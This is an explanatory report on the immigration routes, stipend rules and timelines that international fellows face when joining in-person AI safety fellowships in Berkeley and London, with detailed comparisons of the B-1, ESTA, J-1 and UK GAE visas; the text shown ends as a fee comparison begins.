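# Location, relocation and visas in in-person AI safety fellowships

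## What an in-person fellowship asks of someone from abroad

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. An AI safety fellowship is a short program, usually full-time, that helps people start or deepen work in that field. Most fellowships provide a mentor who already works on the subject, a research project, a stipend, and a cohort that starts and finishes together. "Fellow" means anyone taking part, whatever title the program uses. The fixed in-person period, or main phase, usually lasts 9 to 20 weeks. Several programs then fund selected fellows for an extension phase of up to a year.

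Programs differ in how closely they supervise fellows. Fellows at MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and exchange messages in between, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. LASR Labs puts three or four fellows on a single paper under one supervisor.

The programs gather in a few hubs, meaning cities where many AI safety researchers, employers and shared offices are concentrated. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, describes MATS as the largest technical program and gives cities for several of the others. The main in-person ones are:

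- Berkeley, California: MATS; the Astra Fellowship and Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship*, both at the Constellation research center; and the Fellows Program of the AI company Anthropic
- London: MATS, LASR Labs, the Pivotal Research Fellowship, the Anthropic Fellows Program, and the UK fellowships of GovAI, an AI policy research organization
- Cambridge, England: the ERA:AI Fellowship
- Washington, DC: GovAI's DC fellowship

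Other cities have smaller programs. HeySuccess' *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship* advertises three months of mentored research there, for instance.

### Entering, working, being paid and staying

Applicants who already have work authorization, which is legal permission to work in a country through citizenship, residence or a visa, can accept an offer and book a flight. Everyone else needs to find out whether they may enter the country, whether they may do this particular activity there, whether they may be paid for it and by whom, and how long they may stay. Settling one of these questions doesn't settle the next, and people most often get into difficulty by assuming that it does.

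The four don't always go together. Visitor entry, for example, means entering for a short, permitted activity without work authorization. Business travelers visiting the United States use an online clearance called ESTA if they hold certain nationalities, and a B-1 visa otherwise. According to the US State Department's *FACT SHEET* on B-1 visas, both allow the same activities.

The US State Department's *Tourists and Business Visitors and Mexican Border Crossing Cards* (2026), a chapter of its instructions to consular officers, tells them to refuse a visitor visa unless the applicant has a home abroad that they do not intend to abandon, plans a stay of limited length, and is coming only for legitimate business or pleasure. The first condition fits fellowships awkwardly, because programs exist largely to move people into the field, often into jobs near the program. LASR Labs, for example,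 reports that 90% of its past fellows went on to work in AI safety or security. A candidate can honestly plan to go home when the program ends and also hope to return later for a job, but the officer has to believe that they will go home. Travelers using ESTA skip the consulate, but the clearance only lets them ask for admission at the airport, where an official can still refuse them.

The fact sheet also limits what business visitors may do. They can attend seminars and "undertake independent research", but they cannot perform skilled or unskilled labor. It does not define "independent", and universities that host foreign researchers tend to read the word narrowly. Texas A&M Engineering's *B-1 Visa* advises that the category generally does not suit collaborative or guided research, or practical training on the job. University guidance isn't law, and universities have reasons to be cautious,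 but a fellowship with a mentor looks a good deal like guided research. MATS describes each fellow's work as an independent project done with a mentor's "input and guidance", so the same twelve weeks are both independent and guided. The State Department tells travelers whose plans its guidance does not clearly cover to apply for a more appropriate visa.

Payment is harder still, because a business visitor may not draw a salary from a US source for services connected with the visit. A US host may cover only the actual, reasonable cost of travel, meals, lodging and other basics. The fact sheet doesn't mention stipends, but Brandeis University's *B-1 Visitor and Visa Waiver Program (VWP) for Business* tells visitors that they may not collect a salary or a stipend, and Boston University's *Business Visitor Classifications (B-1/WB)* has the same rule for its own payments. Berkeley Lab tells visiting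 researchers whom it pays that they do not qualify for visa-free entry. The UK has a similar rule, and according to the University of Cambridge, visitors may take nothing from a UK source beyond reasonable travel and subsistence.

These rules depend on where the money comes from, so a researcher whose employer at home keeps paying them is in a much easier position than someone who quit a job to attend.

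Travelers on ESTA can stay for at most 90 days and cannot extend the stay or change immigration status from inside the country, according to the US State Department's *Visa Waiver Program*. A B-1 visitor can usually stay for up to six months, according to MIT's *B-1 Business Visa and WB Visa Waiver for Business*. A typical main phase lasts twelve weeks, or 84 days, so it fits within the ESTA limit. The five-month Astra Fellowship doesn't, and neither does an extension phase spent in the United States. A fellow on ESTA who gets a job offer during the program has to leave the country and apply for a visa from abroad.

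### Why a research stipend fits no category well

Immigration systems sort people by purpose, and a fellowship matches each of the usual purposes only in part.

An in-person fellowship resembles study, since fellows attend seminars and learn a trade, but it offers no degree and usually involves no university. MATS, for example, is independent of UC Berkeley and gives its fellows no student cards, so a fellow has no enrollment on which to base a student visa. A fellowship resembles a visit in its length, but not in its funding. A program that already pays for flights, housing and weekday meals leaves very few expenses for a weekly stipend to reimburse.

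A fellowship also resembles a job. Anthropic's fellows work 40 hours a week for four months at $3,850 a week in the US, which most people would call employment if it weren't labelled a fellowship. Yet ordinary US work visas generally start with a petition from an employer, and many programs do not present themselves as employers. MATS calls its payments private grants for independent research and for taking part in an educational seminar program. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* offers a "salary" of £12,000 for three months of full-time, in-person work, while its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* offered a "stipend" of $21,000 for the same length and type of work.

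Calling a programme a fellowship probably does little to settle which visa someone needs, since officials can look at what the fellow does and who pays. The US and UK have visas that can cover such programmes. The US has the J-1 exchange visitor visa, and the UK has the Government Authorised Exchange visa for training, research and fellowships. Both require a sponsor, so the fellow cannot get one alone.

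### How nationality sorts applicants before merit does

GovAI accepts applications from anywhere in the world, and ERA's *About the Fellowship* sets no formal condition except being 18 or older. Whether an applicant can take up an offer still depends on their citizenship.

Citizens and permanent residents of the host country are in the best position, and some programs admit only people who already have work authorization. GovAI's Washington fellowship did so in 2026. Anthropic requires work authorization in the US, the UK or Canada.

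The next group is people who can enter without a visa. For the United States, these are nationals of 42 countries, made up of most of Europe, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Chile, Israel and a few others. India, China and every African country are excluded. Past travel can also disqualify someone, so a German who has been to Iran or Iraq since March 2011 must generally apply for a visa. The UK's rules are similar. According to IOP's *Visa Information*, written for conference attendees, Americans, Canadians, Australians and EU citizens need only an online authorization for a short visit, while citizens of India, China and Russia must get a visitor visa first.

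Pivotal Research's *Entry & Visa Information* (2024) sent every incoming fellow to the same government questionnaire, with the same answers to give about purpose and length of stay. Whether a fellow needed a visa depended almost entirely on nationality, since all were coming for the same fellowship under the same academic-visitor provision.

People who need a visa face fees, paperwork, a wait and the chance of refusal, and some hosts would rather avoid the process. Outside AI safety, the MRC Laboratory of Medical Sciences' *Undergraduate Summer Programme* in the UK rejects all students who would have to apply for a visa, because its recruitment timetable leaves no time for the process. Sydney AI Safety, which runs a fellowship in Australia, cannot help with visas and warns that the bar is "significantly higher for international applicants". It is unusually open about this, and other selectors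 may well set a higher bar without saying so.

Finally, nationality can bar someone who has a strong application and a willing sponsor. US restrictions from 2025 and 2026 close or suspend the usual visas for citizens of listed countries. The government has also put applications from some nationals on hold, and UC Berkeley's *Hold and Review of USCIS Benefit Applications* covers these holds.

### The weeks between offer and start

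Cohorts have fixed start dates, and selection takes months. A fellow who needs a sponsored visa cannot do much until the offer arrives, because the sponsor issues its documents after that. The fellow then has to get the visa in the time left before the cohort starts.

| Program | Applications closed | Offers | Start | Offer to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, Winter 2027 | September 6, 2026 | Early to mid-November | January 19, 2027 | 9 to 11 weeks |
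| GovAI, London, Winter 2027 | July 12, 2026 | October | January 18, 2027 | 11 to 15 weeks |
| LASR Labs, Winter 2027 | September 20, 2026 | November | January 11, 2027 | 6 to 10 weeks |

Some schedules are tighter. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026) announced a London cohort starting on June 29, which left eight weeks for selection, offers and any visa. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*, OpenAI planned to notify people chosen for its Safety Fellowship by July 25, about seven weeks before the September 14 start.

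Whether such a gap is long enough depends mostly on the consulate. For a J-1, Berkeley Lab allows one month for its own paperwork and then anything from a week to several months for the visa. Other sponsors may be faster or slower. On Berkeley Lab's timeline, someone with a mid-November offer and a quick consulate would be ready about a month before a January 19 start. With a slow consulate, they would miss the start and possibly most of the program.

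GovAI warns fellows that they will have to stay for some time in the country where they applied while their visa application is underway, which is awkward for anyone who studies in one country and holds the passport of another. They may also have to give notice at work or give up a lease before they know the result.

Programs can ease the time pressure a little. GovAI invites applicants who need a decision by a particular date to write in, and MATS may let a fellow arrive late. An earlier application deadline helps more. GovAI closed applications for its summer 2027 fellowships on November 22, 2026, more than six months before the June 7 start.

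### What programs mean by "visa support"

Many programs offer visa support, and the phrase covers at least three different things.

Sponsorship is the strongest form of visa help. An approved organization formally vouches for a person so that they can apply for a particular visa. GovAI says it can sponsor three-month temporary work visas in London. LASR Labs promises only "support", but it names the Government Authorised Exchange route, which requires sponsorship. MATS has variously said that it "provides" the J-1 visa, that the visa is "covered", and, in the announcement for its autumn 2026 cohort, that it offers "J1 visa support if needed". A fellow with a sponsor can still be refused a visa, because the government makes the decision.

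Guidance is much weaker. Constellation lists "Visa Support" among the benefits of its Visiting Fellowship, which it describes as guidance for international applicants on the visa process. Pivotal's 2024 guide offered advice, an invitation letter to show at the border and some financial help, but made the fellow solely responsible for getting the documents. An invitation letter can help visitors prove why they have come, but it doesn't give them permission to work.

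ARENA, a London training course for engineers moving into AI safety, covers visa expenses, according to Larkin. This helps only people who qualify for a visa.

It is less clear whether ERA sponsors visas. ERA offers "visa support" in its description of the fellowship, and elsewhere it lists visas among the costs it covers, along with transport and lodging. This probably means that ERA reimburses visa costs, though it may do more. The application form takes about two hours, so it makes sense for applicants who need a sponsor to email first and ask whether ERA will be one.

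## MATS in Berkeley and the move from visitor entry to the J-1 visa

MATS (2026) told applicants for its summer 2026 cohort that roughly half of its fellows are international. For years it told these fellows to come to Berkeley as business visitors, but during the first half of 2026 it began advertising help with J-1 exchange visas instead. The fellowship itself changed much less, so it is possible to compare the two routes on nearly the same program.

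### Coming as a business visitor

In 2023 the program was called SERI MATS and was a joint project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Its summer cohort began with four weeks of online training, after which selected fellows spent two months in Berkeley. In the call for applications, MATS told people from outside the United States to apply for a B-1 visa for the Berkeley part, or to use ESTA if their nationality allowed it. ESTA took three days to process, while a B-1 could take much longer, depending on where the applicant came from.

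In December 2025, the MATS online FAQ still gave this advice in almost the same words. By then the in-person phase lasted about twelve weeks. The cohort that ran from January 5 to March 27, 2026 needed 82 days in Berkeley, eight fewer than the 90 ESTA allows.

Both times, MATS described itself as an educational seminar and independent research program, which closely matches the wording of the visitor rules. The description had some basis, since in 2023 MATS planned two or three seminars a week and expected fellows to develop their own research direction.

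Other parts of the US State Department's instructions to consular officers suit a fellowship less well. For a legal definition of business, they refer officers to *Matter of Hira*, a decision about a tailor who measured customers in the United States for suits made abroad. The immigration appeals board accepted this as business because the tailor's main place of business was abroad and any profit arose there. Most of the permitted activities likewise support work done mainly abroad. A doctoral student who spends three months in Berkeley on their thesis topic fits that pattern reasonably well. Someone who resigned from a job to attend has no work abroad for the visit to support, and would have to rely on the separate permission for independent research.

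Training is harder than research to fit within visitor status. A B-1 visitor may observe how a business or profession operates, at their own expense, but people who want practical experience through on-the-job training have to qualify for an H, L or J visa. The State Department makes an exception for some trainees who already work abroad, provided their foreign employer keeps paying them. MATS offers workshops on the research process and weekly meetings with a research manager, so an officer could reasonably conclude that the program includes training.

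If an officer sees temporary employment that none of the listed exceptions clearly covers, they must ask the State Department's lawyers for an opinion before issuing a B-1. This adds a step to an application that already has a deadline. The request must give the type of work, its length, and the source and amount of any salary.

### The stipend as a private grant

Payment was the most awkward part of the visitor route. In the December 2025 FAQ, MATS told applicants that it could not provide funding itself. Another nonprofit, AI Safety Support, had offered a $14,400 stipend for completing the program. MATS asked fellows to treat the money as private grants from AI Safety Support, "not MATS".

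MATS gave this description in an answer about tax and did not connect it to visas, but it is relevant to the visa rule, which covers only a salary from a US source for services. A grant for someone's own research is arguably neither a salary nor a payment for services, and the argument is stronger when the money comes from somebody other than the host.

The label might not settle the matter. Fellows who worked fewer than 40 hours a week, or fewer than twelve weeks, got a proportionally smaller stipend, as they would with wages. The FAQ also did not specify which country AI Safety Support paid from. When the State Department defines a foreign employer, it requires an office and a payroll abroad. Visitors may accept an honorarium for academic activities such as lecturing, but only for activities of up to nine days at any one institution, so that exception would not cover a twelve-week program.

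### The applicant who needed J-1 papers

A consulate asked at least one applicant to the 2023 cohort for J-1 documents at an interview for a combined business and tourist visa, according to the applicant's comment under the MATS call. The applicant then needed the organizers to supply a Form DS-2019, the certificate that a J-1 sponsor issues, but the consulate did not require a second interview.

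The applicant advised others to emphasize the program's "training" over its "research". This seems to conflict with the State Department's rules, which permit independent research on a B-1 but direct people who want on-the-job training to other visas, including the J-1. The applicant may still have read the interview correctly, because foreign researchers commonly come to US institutions on J-1 visas, and an officer who hears "research" may well think of a J-1 first.

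This is one person's account, so it doesn't show how often such things happened. But it illustrates a weakness of the visitor route. A single officer can decide that a program needs a different visa, and if the program has no sponsor, the fellow cannot supply the papers.

Others in the thread worried about waiting times. One suggested traveling to a country with a shorter queue for B-1 interviews and applying there. Another had tried this for a different country's visa, but the consulate turned them away because it could only check financial documents from local banks.

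### When MATS changed its advice

MATS added J-1 support to its advertised benefits between mid-January and early June 2026. For the summer cohort, whose applications closed on January 18, it listed benefits including housing, meals and travel, but not help with visas. For the autumn cohort, whose applications closed on June 7, it offered J-1 support to anyone who needed it, and it advertised "immigration support for our Berkeley office" in a June 3 mailing (MATS, 2026). By the winter 2027 cohort, MATS promised J-1 visas to "non-American participants" in its FAQ and had removed the advice about ESTA and the B-1.

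These dates only show what MATS told applicants, and it may have arranged J-1s for individual fellows earlier. The December 2025 FAQ was also partly out of date, since it listed the winter 2026 cohort's dates next to those of the previous summer's cohort. It is least clear which advice applied to the summer 2026 cohort, because MATS planned to make those offers between mid-March and early April, after the first set of advice and before the second.

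MATS gave no reason for the change in any of these announcements, but the extension phase may have contributed. According to the MATS call for winter 2027, more than 80% of fellows who apply for an extension get one, and it lasts 6 to 12 months. Neither ESTA nor an ordinary B-1 stay is long enough for that. In December 2025 MATS made London the default location for extensions, which avoided the problem. It now encourages fellows to spend them in Berkeley, London or Washington.

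MATS also now pays the stipend itself and arranges the money for extensions, which fellows previously had to secure from outside funders. This arrangement would have been hard to reconcile with the B-1 payment rule, but it is normal on a J-1. It is unclear whether MATS changed the visa so that it could change the funding, or the other way round.

New government guidance is a less likely explanation. The American Immigration Lawyers Association posted the State Department's *U.S. Business Visas (B-1) and Allowable Uses* (2026) on June 8, after MATS had begun advertising J-1 support, and the document mostly summarizes rules consular officers already had.

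### Finding a sponsor

The J-1 is a visa for an exchange program that the State Department supervises. Only organizations the department has designated can sponsor visitors, and they must monitor the exchange after the visitor arrives. According to *J-1 Research Scholar*, Nice's 2026 guide for immigration lawyers, the designated sponsors include all the major US research universities and a handful of "umbrella" nonprofits, such as Cultural Vistas and the American Immigration Council, which sponsor people on behalf of other hosts.

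A host that is not itself a designated J-1 sponsor can work with an umbrella sponsor. The State Department's *Hosting STEM Exchange Visitors* describes a process in which the sponsor finds and screens candidates, the host chooses among them, and the sponsor issues the documents. MATS selects its fellows by matching the rankings of mentors and applicants, so a third-party sponsor would presumably screen people MATS had already chosen. A fellow could then win a place but turn out to be ineligible for the visa.

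MATS does not name a J-1 sponsor in its FAQ or in its calls for the autumn 2026 and winter 2027 cohorts. The sponsor seems most likely to be an umbrella nonprofit, because MATS is independent of UC Berkeley, but MATS could also hold its own designation or work through another university. Fellows have good reason to ask who the sponsor is, because sponsors work at different speeds and the J-1 category affects what a fellow can do afterwards.

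### Which J-1 category

A sponsor may accept only people who meet the criteria for one of the categories in US federal regulations, according to *Categories of participant eligibility* in the eCFR, the government's online edition. Four of these categories could plausibly cover a MATS fellow.

**Short-term scholars** come to lecture, observe, consult or take part in seminars and workshops, according to the University of San Francisco's *Scholar Categories and Status Conditions*. They may stay for up to six months, which is long enough for the main phase, but they cannot extend their stay or change status. A fellow who wanted to do the extension in Berkeley would therefore be in the wrong category.

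**Research scholars** can stay for three weeks to five years, according to Berkeley Lab. Most international postdocs use this category, and it seems to suit MATS best because it covers research and leaves room for a year's extension. Nice writes that it has historically been open to people with at least a bachelor's degree in a STEM subject, a requirement that empirical and theoretical researchers should have little difficulty meeting. It may be harder to make the case for fellows in the policy track or the track for people founding new organizations, although *J-1 Research Scholar Visa Status* (2025), from the US think tank IFP, argues that the category can include founders whose work is research.

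Someone who has been a J-1 research scholar cannot return in that category for 24 months after the program ends, according to Idaho State University's *J Program Participation Restrictions*. A fellow who spent twelve weeks at MATS as a research scholar and then went home could not take up a postdoc in the same category the following year. Most people who have held J status in the previous twelve months also can't start as research scholars, although time as a short-term scholar doesn't count against them.

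J-1 interns must be full-time students at a college or university outside the United States, or have graduated from one within the previous twelve months. Trainees need work experience in their field gained outside the United States. For both, the eCFR requires the sponsor to secure a placement and a signed training plan (Form DS-7002) before issuing the DS-2019.

MATS accepts anyone who is 18 or older and does not require experience in AI safety, so an occasional fellow may fit none of these categories.

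### From the offer to the airport

After agreeing to take a fellow, a sponsor must verify that the fellow can cover living expenses and has access to health insurance. The money can come from the sponsor, the host, a grant or the fellow's savings. IFP specifically includes grants and fellowships paid directly to the individual. The private grant that was hard to classify under the B-1 rules therefore counts as ordinary proof of funds for a J-1.

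The sponsor then issues Form DS-2019, which includes the field of research, the funding and the start date. The fellow pays a $220 fee for SEVIS, the government's database of students and exchange visitors, and applies to a consulate for the visa. Unlike most US work visas, the J-1 does not require a petition to the immigration service, USCIS.

The fellow still has to satisfy a consular officer at an interview. J-1 applicants, like visitors, must keep a home abroad, so a candidate who hopes for a job in Berkeley still faces much the same question about meeting that condition. However, the candidate now has a sponsor's certificate and no longer has to explain why a visitor is receiving a stipend.

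The fellow has to check in with the sponsor after arriving. MIT's *How do I get a J-1 visa stamp?* warns its scholars that their J-1 status becomes invalid if they don't register within 30 days of the start date on the DS-2019. Later changes may take longer than before, because under a 2026 rule J-1 stays have a fixed end date and USCIS decides on extensions.

### The two-year rule

Some J-1 visitors must spend two years in their home country after the program before they can get permanent residence or an H or L visa, or change to almost any other status from inside the United States. The rule can apply because of government funding, or because the State Department's Skills List covers the visitor's country and field. For MATS fellows, whose funding is private, the list is more likely to be the reason. The department revised the list in late 2024, so older advice about particular countries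 may be wrong.

The H category includes the H-1B, the usual visa for skilled jobs in the United States. A fellow under the two-year rule who gets an offer from a Berkeley employer after the program would normally have to decline it, postpone it, or find another route. Entering on a B-1 or ESTA does not trigger the rule. For some nationalities, the J-1 therefore makes it easier to attend MATS but harder to take the kind of job the program is meant to lead to. It makes sense to check before accepting whether the rule will apply.

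### The dates for winter 2027

The winter 2027 cohort runs from January 19 to April 10, which is 82 days counting both the first and last days. Under ESTA, a fellow could have arrived about a week early and stayed to the end within the 90-day limit, so the length of the main phase did not force MATS to change visas. A six-month extension in Berkeley would last until about October 10, nearly nine months after the start, and a twelve-month extension until April 2028.

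The J-1 leaves much less spare time before the program. The *J-1 Sponsorship Application* from MUSC, a medical university in South Carolina, lists a processing time of four weeks from the day a complete application arrives, about the same as Berkeley Lab's. The table applies those four weeks, and a slower alternative, to offers sent in the first half of November.

| Offer | Time before the DS-2019 is ready | DS-2019 ready | Days left for the visa |
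|---|---|---|---|
| November 2 | 4 weeks | November 30 | 50 |
| November 13 | 4 weeks | December 11 | 39 |
| November 13 | 1 week to gather papers, then 4 weeks | December 18 | 32 |
| November 13 | 3 months | February 13 | None |

The last row assumes three months, the minimum in the "3–5 months" that Mass General Brigham's *J-1 Visa* gives for its sponsorship process. At five months, the papers would be ready on April 13, three days after the program finished. Hospitals may well be slower than a nonprofit whose main work is sponsoring visitors, but the range shows how much the timing depends on a sponsor whom the fellow doesn't choose.

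In the middle two rows, the fellow has four to six weeks, over Christmas and New Year, to get an interview, pass it and get their passport back. If a slow consulate took ten weeks from December 11, the visa would arrive on February 19. For a January 19 start, that is one day after MIT's 30-day limit, and the fellow would have missed more than four of the twelve weeks.

MATS lists the J-1 among the costs it covers, but this doesn't shorten the wait at a consulate. Fellows already in the United States on a student visa may be able to avoid that wait by changing to J-1 status without leaving the country, and Nice notes that USCIS offers faster processing for this. Others can ask to arrive late or take part remotely, or they can work from the London office, though MATS offers no visa support there.

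The J-1 route has made the requirements more similar across nationalities. In 2023, a French fellow could get ESTA approval in three days, while an Indian fellow had to wait for a B-1 interview and might be refused. Now both need a sponsor, a DS-2019 and a visa. The process takes the French fellow several weeks longer, but the J-1 allows them to be paid and to stay on. The Indian fellow still needs a consulate's approval, but for a visa designed for this kind of stay.

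### Why J-1 fellows cannot attend part time

MATS normally asks for 40 hours a week. It can reduce this to 20 for exceptionally strong candidates with other significant responsibilities, but those who would need a J-1 to work in the US can take part half-time only remotely or from the UK.

MATS gives no reason for this rule. If it uses the trainee or intern category, the regulations require the program to be full-time, with at least 32 hours a week. For the scholar categories, the reason is probably that the sponsor approves a particular activity at a particular site and has to confirm the funding for it. MATS pays part-time fellows proportionally less, so a fellow working 20 hours a week would have only half the stipend to show as proof of funds. They would also spend half the week on something the sponsor had not approved, such as a job or a degree at home.

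This rules out a group that the visitor route could accommodate more easily. A researcher still paid by an employer abroad could in principle have come to Berkeley on a B-1 and spent half the week on MATS and the rest on their own work.

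## Three London programs and two UK immigration routes

LASR Labs, Pivotal and GovAI all run full-time fellowships in London with funding and research supervision. Pivotal's lasts nine weeks, GovAI's twelve and LASR's thirteen. In its 2024 guide, Pivotal told fellows to enter the UK as visitors, while LASR and GovAI offer help with work visas. Americans can visit the UK without a visa but generally can't work there without one, so whether they need a visa may depend on which program they join.

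### Entering as an academic visitor

Standard Visitor is the UK's immigration category for tourists, business travelers and most other people on short trips. In May 2024, Pivotal told incoming fellows to enter as Standard Visitors, under the provision for academic visits. Visitors don't need a sponsor, but each fellow had to satisfy an official that they were coming for a permitted activity, could support themselves and would leave at the end of their visit.

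Pivotal suggested that fellows could show they would leave the UK with a return ticket, proof that they were partway through a degree, evidence of family responsibilities at home, or an employer's letter granting leave. It expected a return ticket to be enough in most cases, which may be right for someone who needs no visa and only has to answer questions at the airport. But Pivotal also listed flight and hotel bookings among the documents to avoid in visit applications, so a fellow who needed a visa would want stronger evidence. Someone who had resigned from a job to attend would have no employer's letter.

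The guide did not cover everyone, so Pivotal asked people to get in touch if they had a criminal record, if the UK had refused them entry before, or if they planned to stay longer than six months or take another job during the same visit.

### What a visiting researcher may do

As of May 2025, the UK government's *Immigration Rules Appendix Visitor* permitted visiting academics, scientists and researchers to collaborate, gather information and conduct research. The research could be independent or for a specific project directly related to their job abroad. Visitors could also attend seminars.

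This provision was fairly new when Pivotal wrote its guide. According to the law firm DavidsonMorris (2026), the government expanded the research open to academic visitors in January 2024 to include independent research. A fellow without a research job abroad has to rely on this change.

The UK wording suits a mentored project better than the B-1 rules do, because it explicitly permits collaboration.

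It is less clear who counts as a researcher, because the list of permitted activities doesn't define the word. Past Pivotal fellows have ranged from first-year undergraduates to experienced professionals without degrees, according to Häberli and colleagues. A doctoral student working on a related thesis should have little trouble qualifying, but a software engineer changing careers may find it harder.

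It's also unclear how much supervision a project can involve and still count as independent. In GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, fellows do "independent research on a topic of their choice", with advice from a supervisor. LASR Labs has fellows rank a set of projects and then assigns each fellow to a team. GovAI's fellowship is closer to the visitor wording than LASR Labs' is, but GovAI offers a work visa.

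DavidsonMorris, a law firm, warns that the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, defines the permitted activities narrowly and will refuse an application if it thinks the activity is really employment. The firm sells immigration advice, so it has some reason to stress the difficulties, but universities that regularly host visiting researchers also find the distinction hard to make. The University of Bristol's *Temporary work and visitor visas* tells staff that it can be difficult to choose between the student, temporary worker and visitor routes.

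### Payment on a visit

The rule that limits visitors to reasonable travel and subsistence costs has an exception for certain paid engagements. Visitors must complete these within 30 days of arriving, so the exception could not cover a nine-week fellowship.

In 2024 Pivotal described its stipend as money for living expenses. It mentioned the stipend in the invitation letter and suggested that fellows show the letter as evidence that they could support themselves. An official who read the letter would know about the stipend and could ask about it. In the guide, Pivotal did not say how large a stipend could be and still count as subsistence.

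GovAI now calls its £12,000 London payment a salary. It called the payment a "stipend" in *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track*, but offered to sponsor the same visa both times.

### The six-month limit and Pivotal's current position

The guide covered stays of up to six months, which is long enough for Pivotal's main phase but not for a full extension. The summer 2026 cohort ran from June 29 to August 28, and Pivotal offered up to six more months of funding, mentorship and workspace. A fellow who arrived on June 29 would have reached the six-month limit in late December, but a full extension would have lasted until the end of February. The limit would have affected many fellows, since about 90% of extension applications in the previous cohort succeeded.

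Academics can visit for up to twelve months, but few fellows would qualify. According to LSE's *Overseas Visitors*, academic visitors must hold an academic post abroad, be highly qualified in their field and be on sabbatical from their employer. They also need a visa whatever their nationality.

It is unclear which route Pivotal now recommends. Its calls for the two 2026 cohorts described the stipend, housing support and extensions, but apparently not how fellows should enter the country. Pivotal may still use visitor entry, or it may have changed its practice as MATS did in Berkeley. Applicants can't count on working from home instead, because the call for the earlier cohort allowed remote participation only in exceptional circumstances. Applicants from abroad should ask which route applies to the main phase and whether it also covers an extension in London.

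### The Government Authorised Exchange route, step by step

In its calls for summer 2026 and winter 2027, LASR promised fellows without work authorization "support for visas under the Government Authorised Exchange programme" (GAE), a temporary work visa.

Every GAE visa belongs to an exchange scheme that a government department has endorsed and the Home Office has approved. Free Movement's *Immigration Rules Appendix Government Authorised Exchange Schemes* (2026) lists 32, including narrow ones for optometrists and for gardeners at Kew. None is specifically for AI safety fellowships. A new scheme seems unlikely, because the Home Office wants to avoid "unnecessary proliferation" and asks for a compelling case.

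The Home Office normally doesn't let individual employers sponsor GAE workers, even if they already sponsor people for other work visas. This is meant to prevent abuse and small, isolated schemes, according to its guidance *Sponsor a Government Authorised Exchange worker* (2026). Instead, an "overarching sponsor" runs the scheme and places the worker with a host employer, much as an umbrella sponsor does for the J-1. The exceptions are universities, embassies with a special agreement, and organizations endorsed by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funding agency.

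The sponsor issues a certificate of sponsorship, an electronic record with a reference number that the fellow needs in order to apply for the visa. The sponsor pays £55 for it, according to Mondaq's *UK visa and immigration fee changes from 8 April 2026*. The certificate includes the fellow's duties, hours, workplace, salary and dates. The sponsor also has to explain why the role is "supernumerary", meaning it is additional to the host's normal staff and does not fill a vacancy. This should be easy for a fellowship, because nobody would be hired to do the fellow's project if the fellow didn't come. The role must also be on the government's list of sufficiently skilled occupations.

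Under the *Immigration Rules Appendix Temporary Work*, a GAE role must comply with the National Minimum Wage, whereas a visitor's stipend cannot exceed reasonable expenses. LASR's £15,000 for thirteen weeks comes to about £29 an hour for a 40-hour week, well above the minimum wage.

**The visa application.** The fellow applies online, pays the fees and proves their identity, which may require an appointment. They must also have held at least £1,270 for 28 days, unless the sponsor agrees to cover their first month if necessary. According to the government's guide, *Government Authorised Exchange visa (Temporary Work)*, people applying from abroad usually get a decision within three weeks of completing these steps. They can apply up to three months before the start date, and must apply within three months of getting the certificate.

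The GAE visa covers the dates of the role, plus up to 14 days on either side. A fellow in LASR's winter 2027 cohort, which runs from January 11 to April 9, could arrive as early as December 28 and stay until April 23. GAE workers can do a second job for up to 20 hours a week and bring a partner, who may also work.

Work experience schemes last up to 12 months, and research and training schemes up to 24. Someone on a shorter visa can apply to extend it up to the scheme's limit, which allows a long extension phase if the sponsor agrees.

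A GAE visa does not lead to settlement (permanent residence), and holders cannot take a permanent job while on it. However, a fellow who gets a job offer may be able to stay. According to the University of Bristol's *Temporary Work* page, GAE workers can now switch to a Skilled Worker visa, the UK's main work visa, without leaving the country. This matters especially for LASR, which wants to help fellows get full-time AI safety jobs.

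Switching into the GAE route is much harder. A visitor who wants a sponsored extension normally has to leave the UK and apply from abroad. International students who have completed a UK degree can switch from inside the UK for an internship of up to 12 months that is directly related to the degree, as long as the sponsor does not plan to employ them afterwards.

### Who could sponsor LASR's fellows

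LASR does not name a scheme or sponsor in either call. In June 2026, UKRI's *Licensed sponsoring organisations for Temporary Work visa schemes* did not list Arcadia Impact, which runs LASR. LASR therefore probably works with an overarching sponsor, although it could have gained UKRI's endorsement since then.

The choice of scheme affects who can get a visa. BUNAC, an exchange organization, runs a scheme for students and recent graduates, and the recruitment company GTI runs one for undergraduates and graduates. The law firm Fragomen sponsors "young people and future business leaders" who want experience at a UK company. LASR's past fellows range from undergraduates to engineers who had spent a decade at Google. An undergraduate would fit any of these schemes fairly well, but such an engineer might not fit the first two. As with the J-1 at MATS, a fellow could be offered a place and then be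 ineligible for the visa.

UKRI's scheme for businesses looks like a better match for experienced researchers. *Temporary visas for short-term research and innovation in the UK* lists artificial intelligence among the eligible technologies and covers researchers as well as interns. A business must have received research and innovation funding in the past five years, and a grant of at least £40,000 from a philanthropic early-stage funder can count. If UKRI accepts an AI safety organization that runs on philanthropic grants as a business doing research or innovation, the organization might qualify and could then sponsor fellows itself.

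### Which visa GovAI sponsors

GovAI doesn't name the three-month work visa that it sponsors for London, but it is almost certainly the GAE visa.

The Home Office's guidance for sponsors, *Workers and Temporary Workers*, lists eleven Temporary Worker routes. Most are for other groups, such as seasonal workers, religious workers, performers and staff transferring to their company's UK branch. The Charity Worker visa is for unpaid voluntary work, so it does not suit a nonprofit like GovAI that pays its fellows £12,000. Only the GAE route explicitly covers research and fellowships.

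The three months are the length of GovAI's fellowship, and a GAE visa can last much longer. GovAI was not on UKRI's June 2026 list either, so another organization may be the formal sponsor, even though GovAI says it can sponsor.

GovAI's warning about staying in the country of application also applies to the GAE visa, because fellows must obtain it before they travel and may need to attend an appointment to prove their identity. Even Americans who are used to visiting London without a visa would be refused entry if they flew in before the decision and tried to enter as GAE workers.

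### An Indian and an American applicant

Suppose an Indian and an American both want to spend about three months at a London fellowship, and neither has UK work authorization. The table uses fees from UK Visas and Immigration's *Home Office immigration and nationality fees, 8 April 2026* (2026). The department has since issued a new list dated October 8, linked from its *UK visa fees* page, so applicants should check the current amounts.

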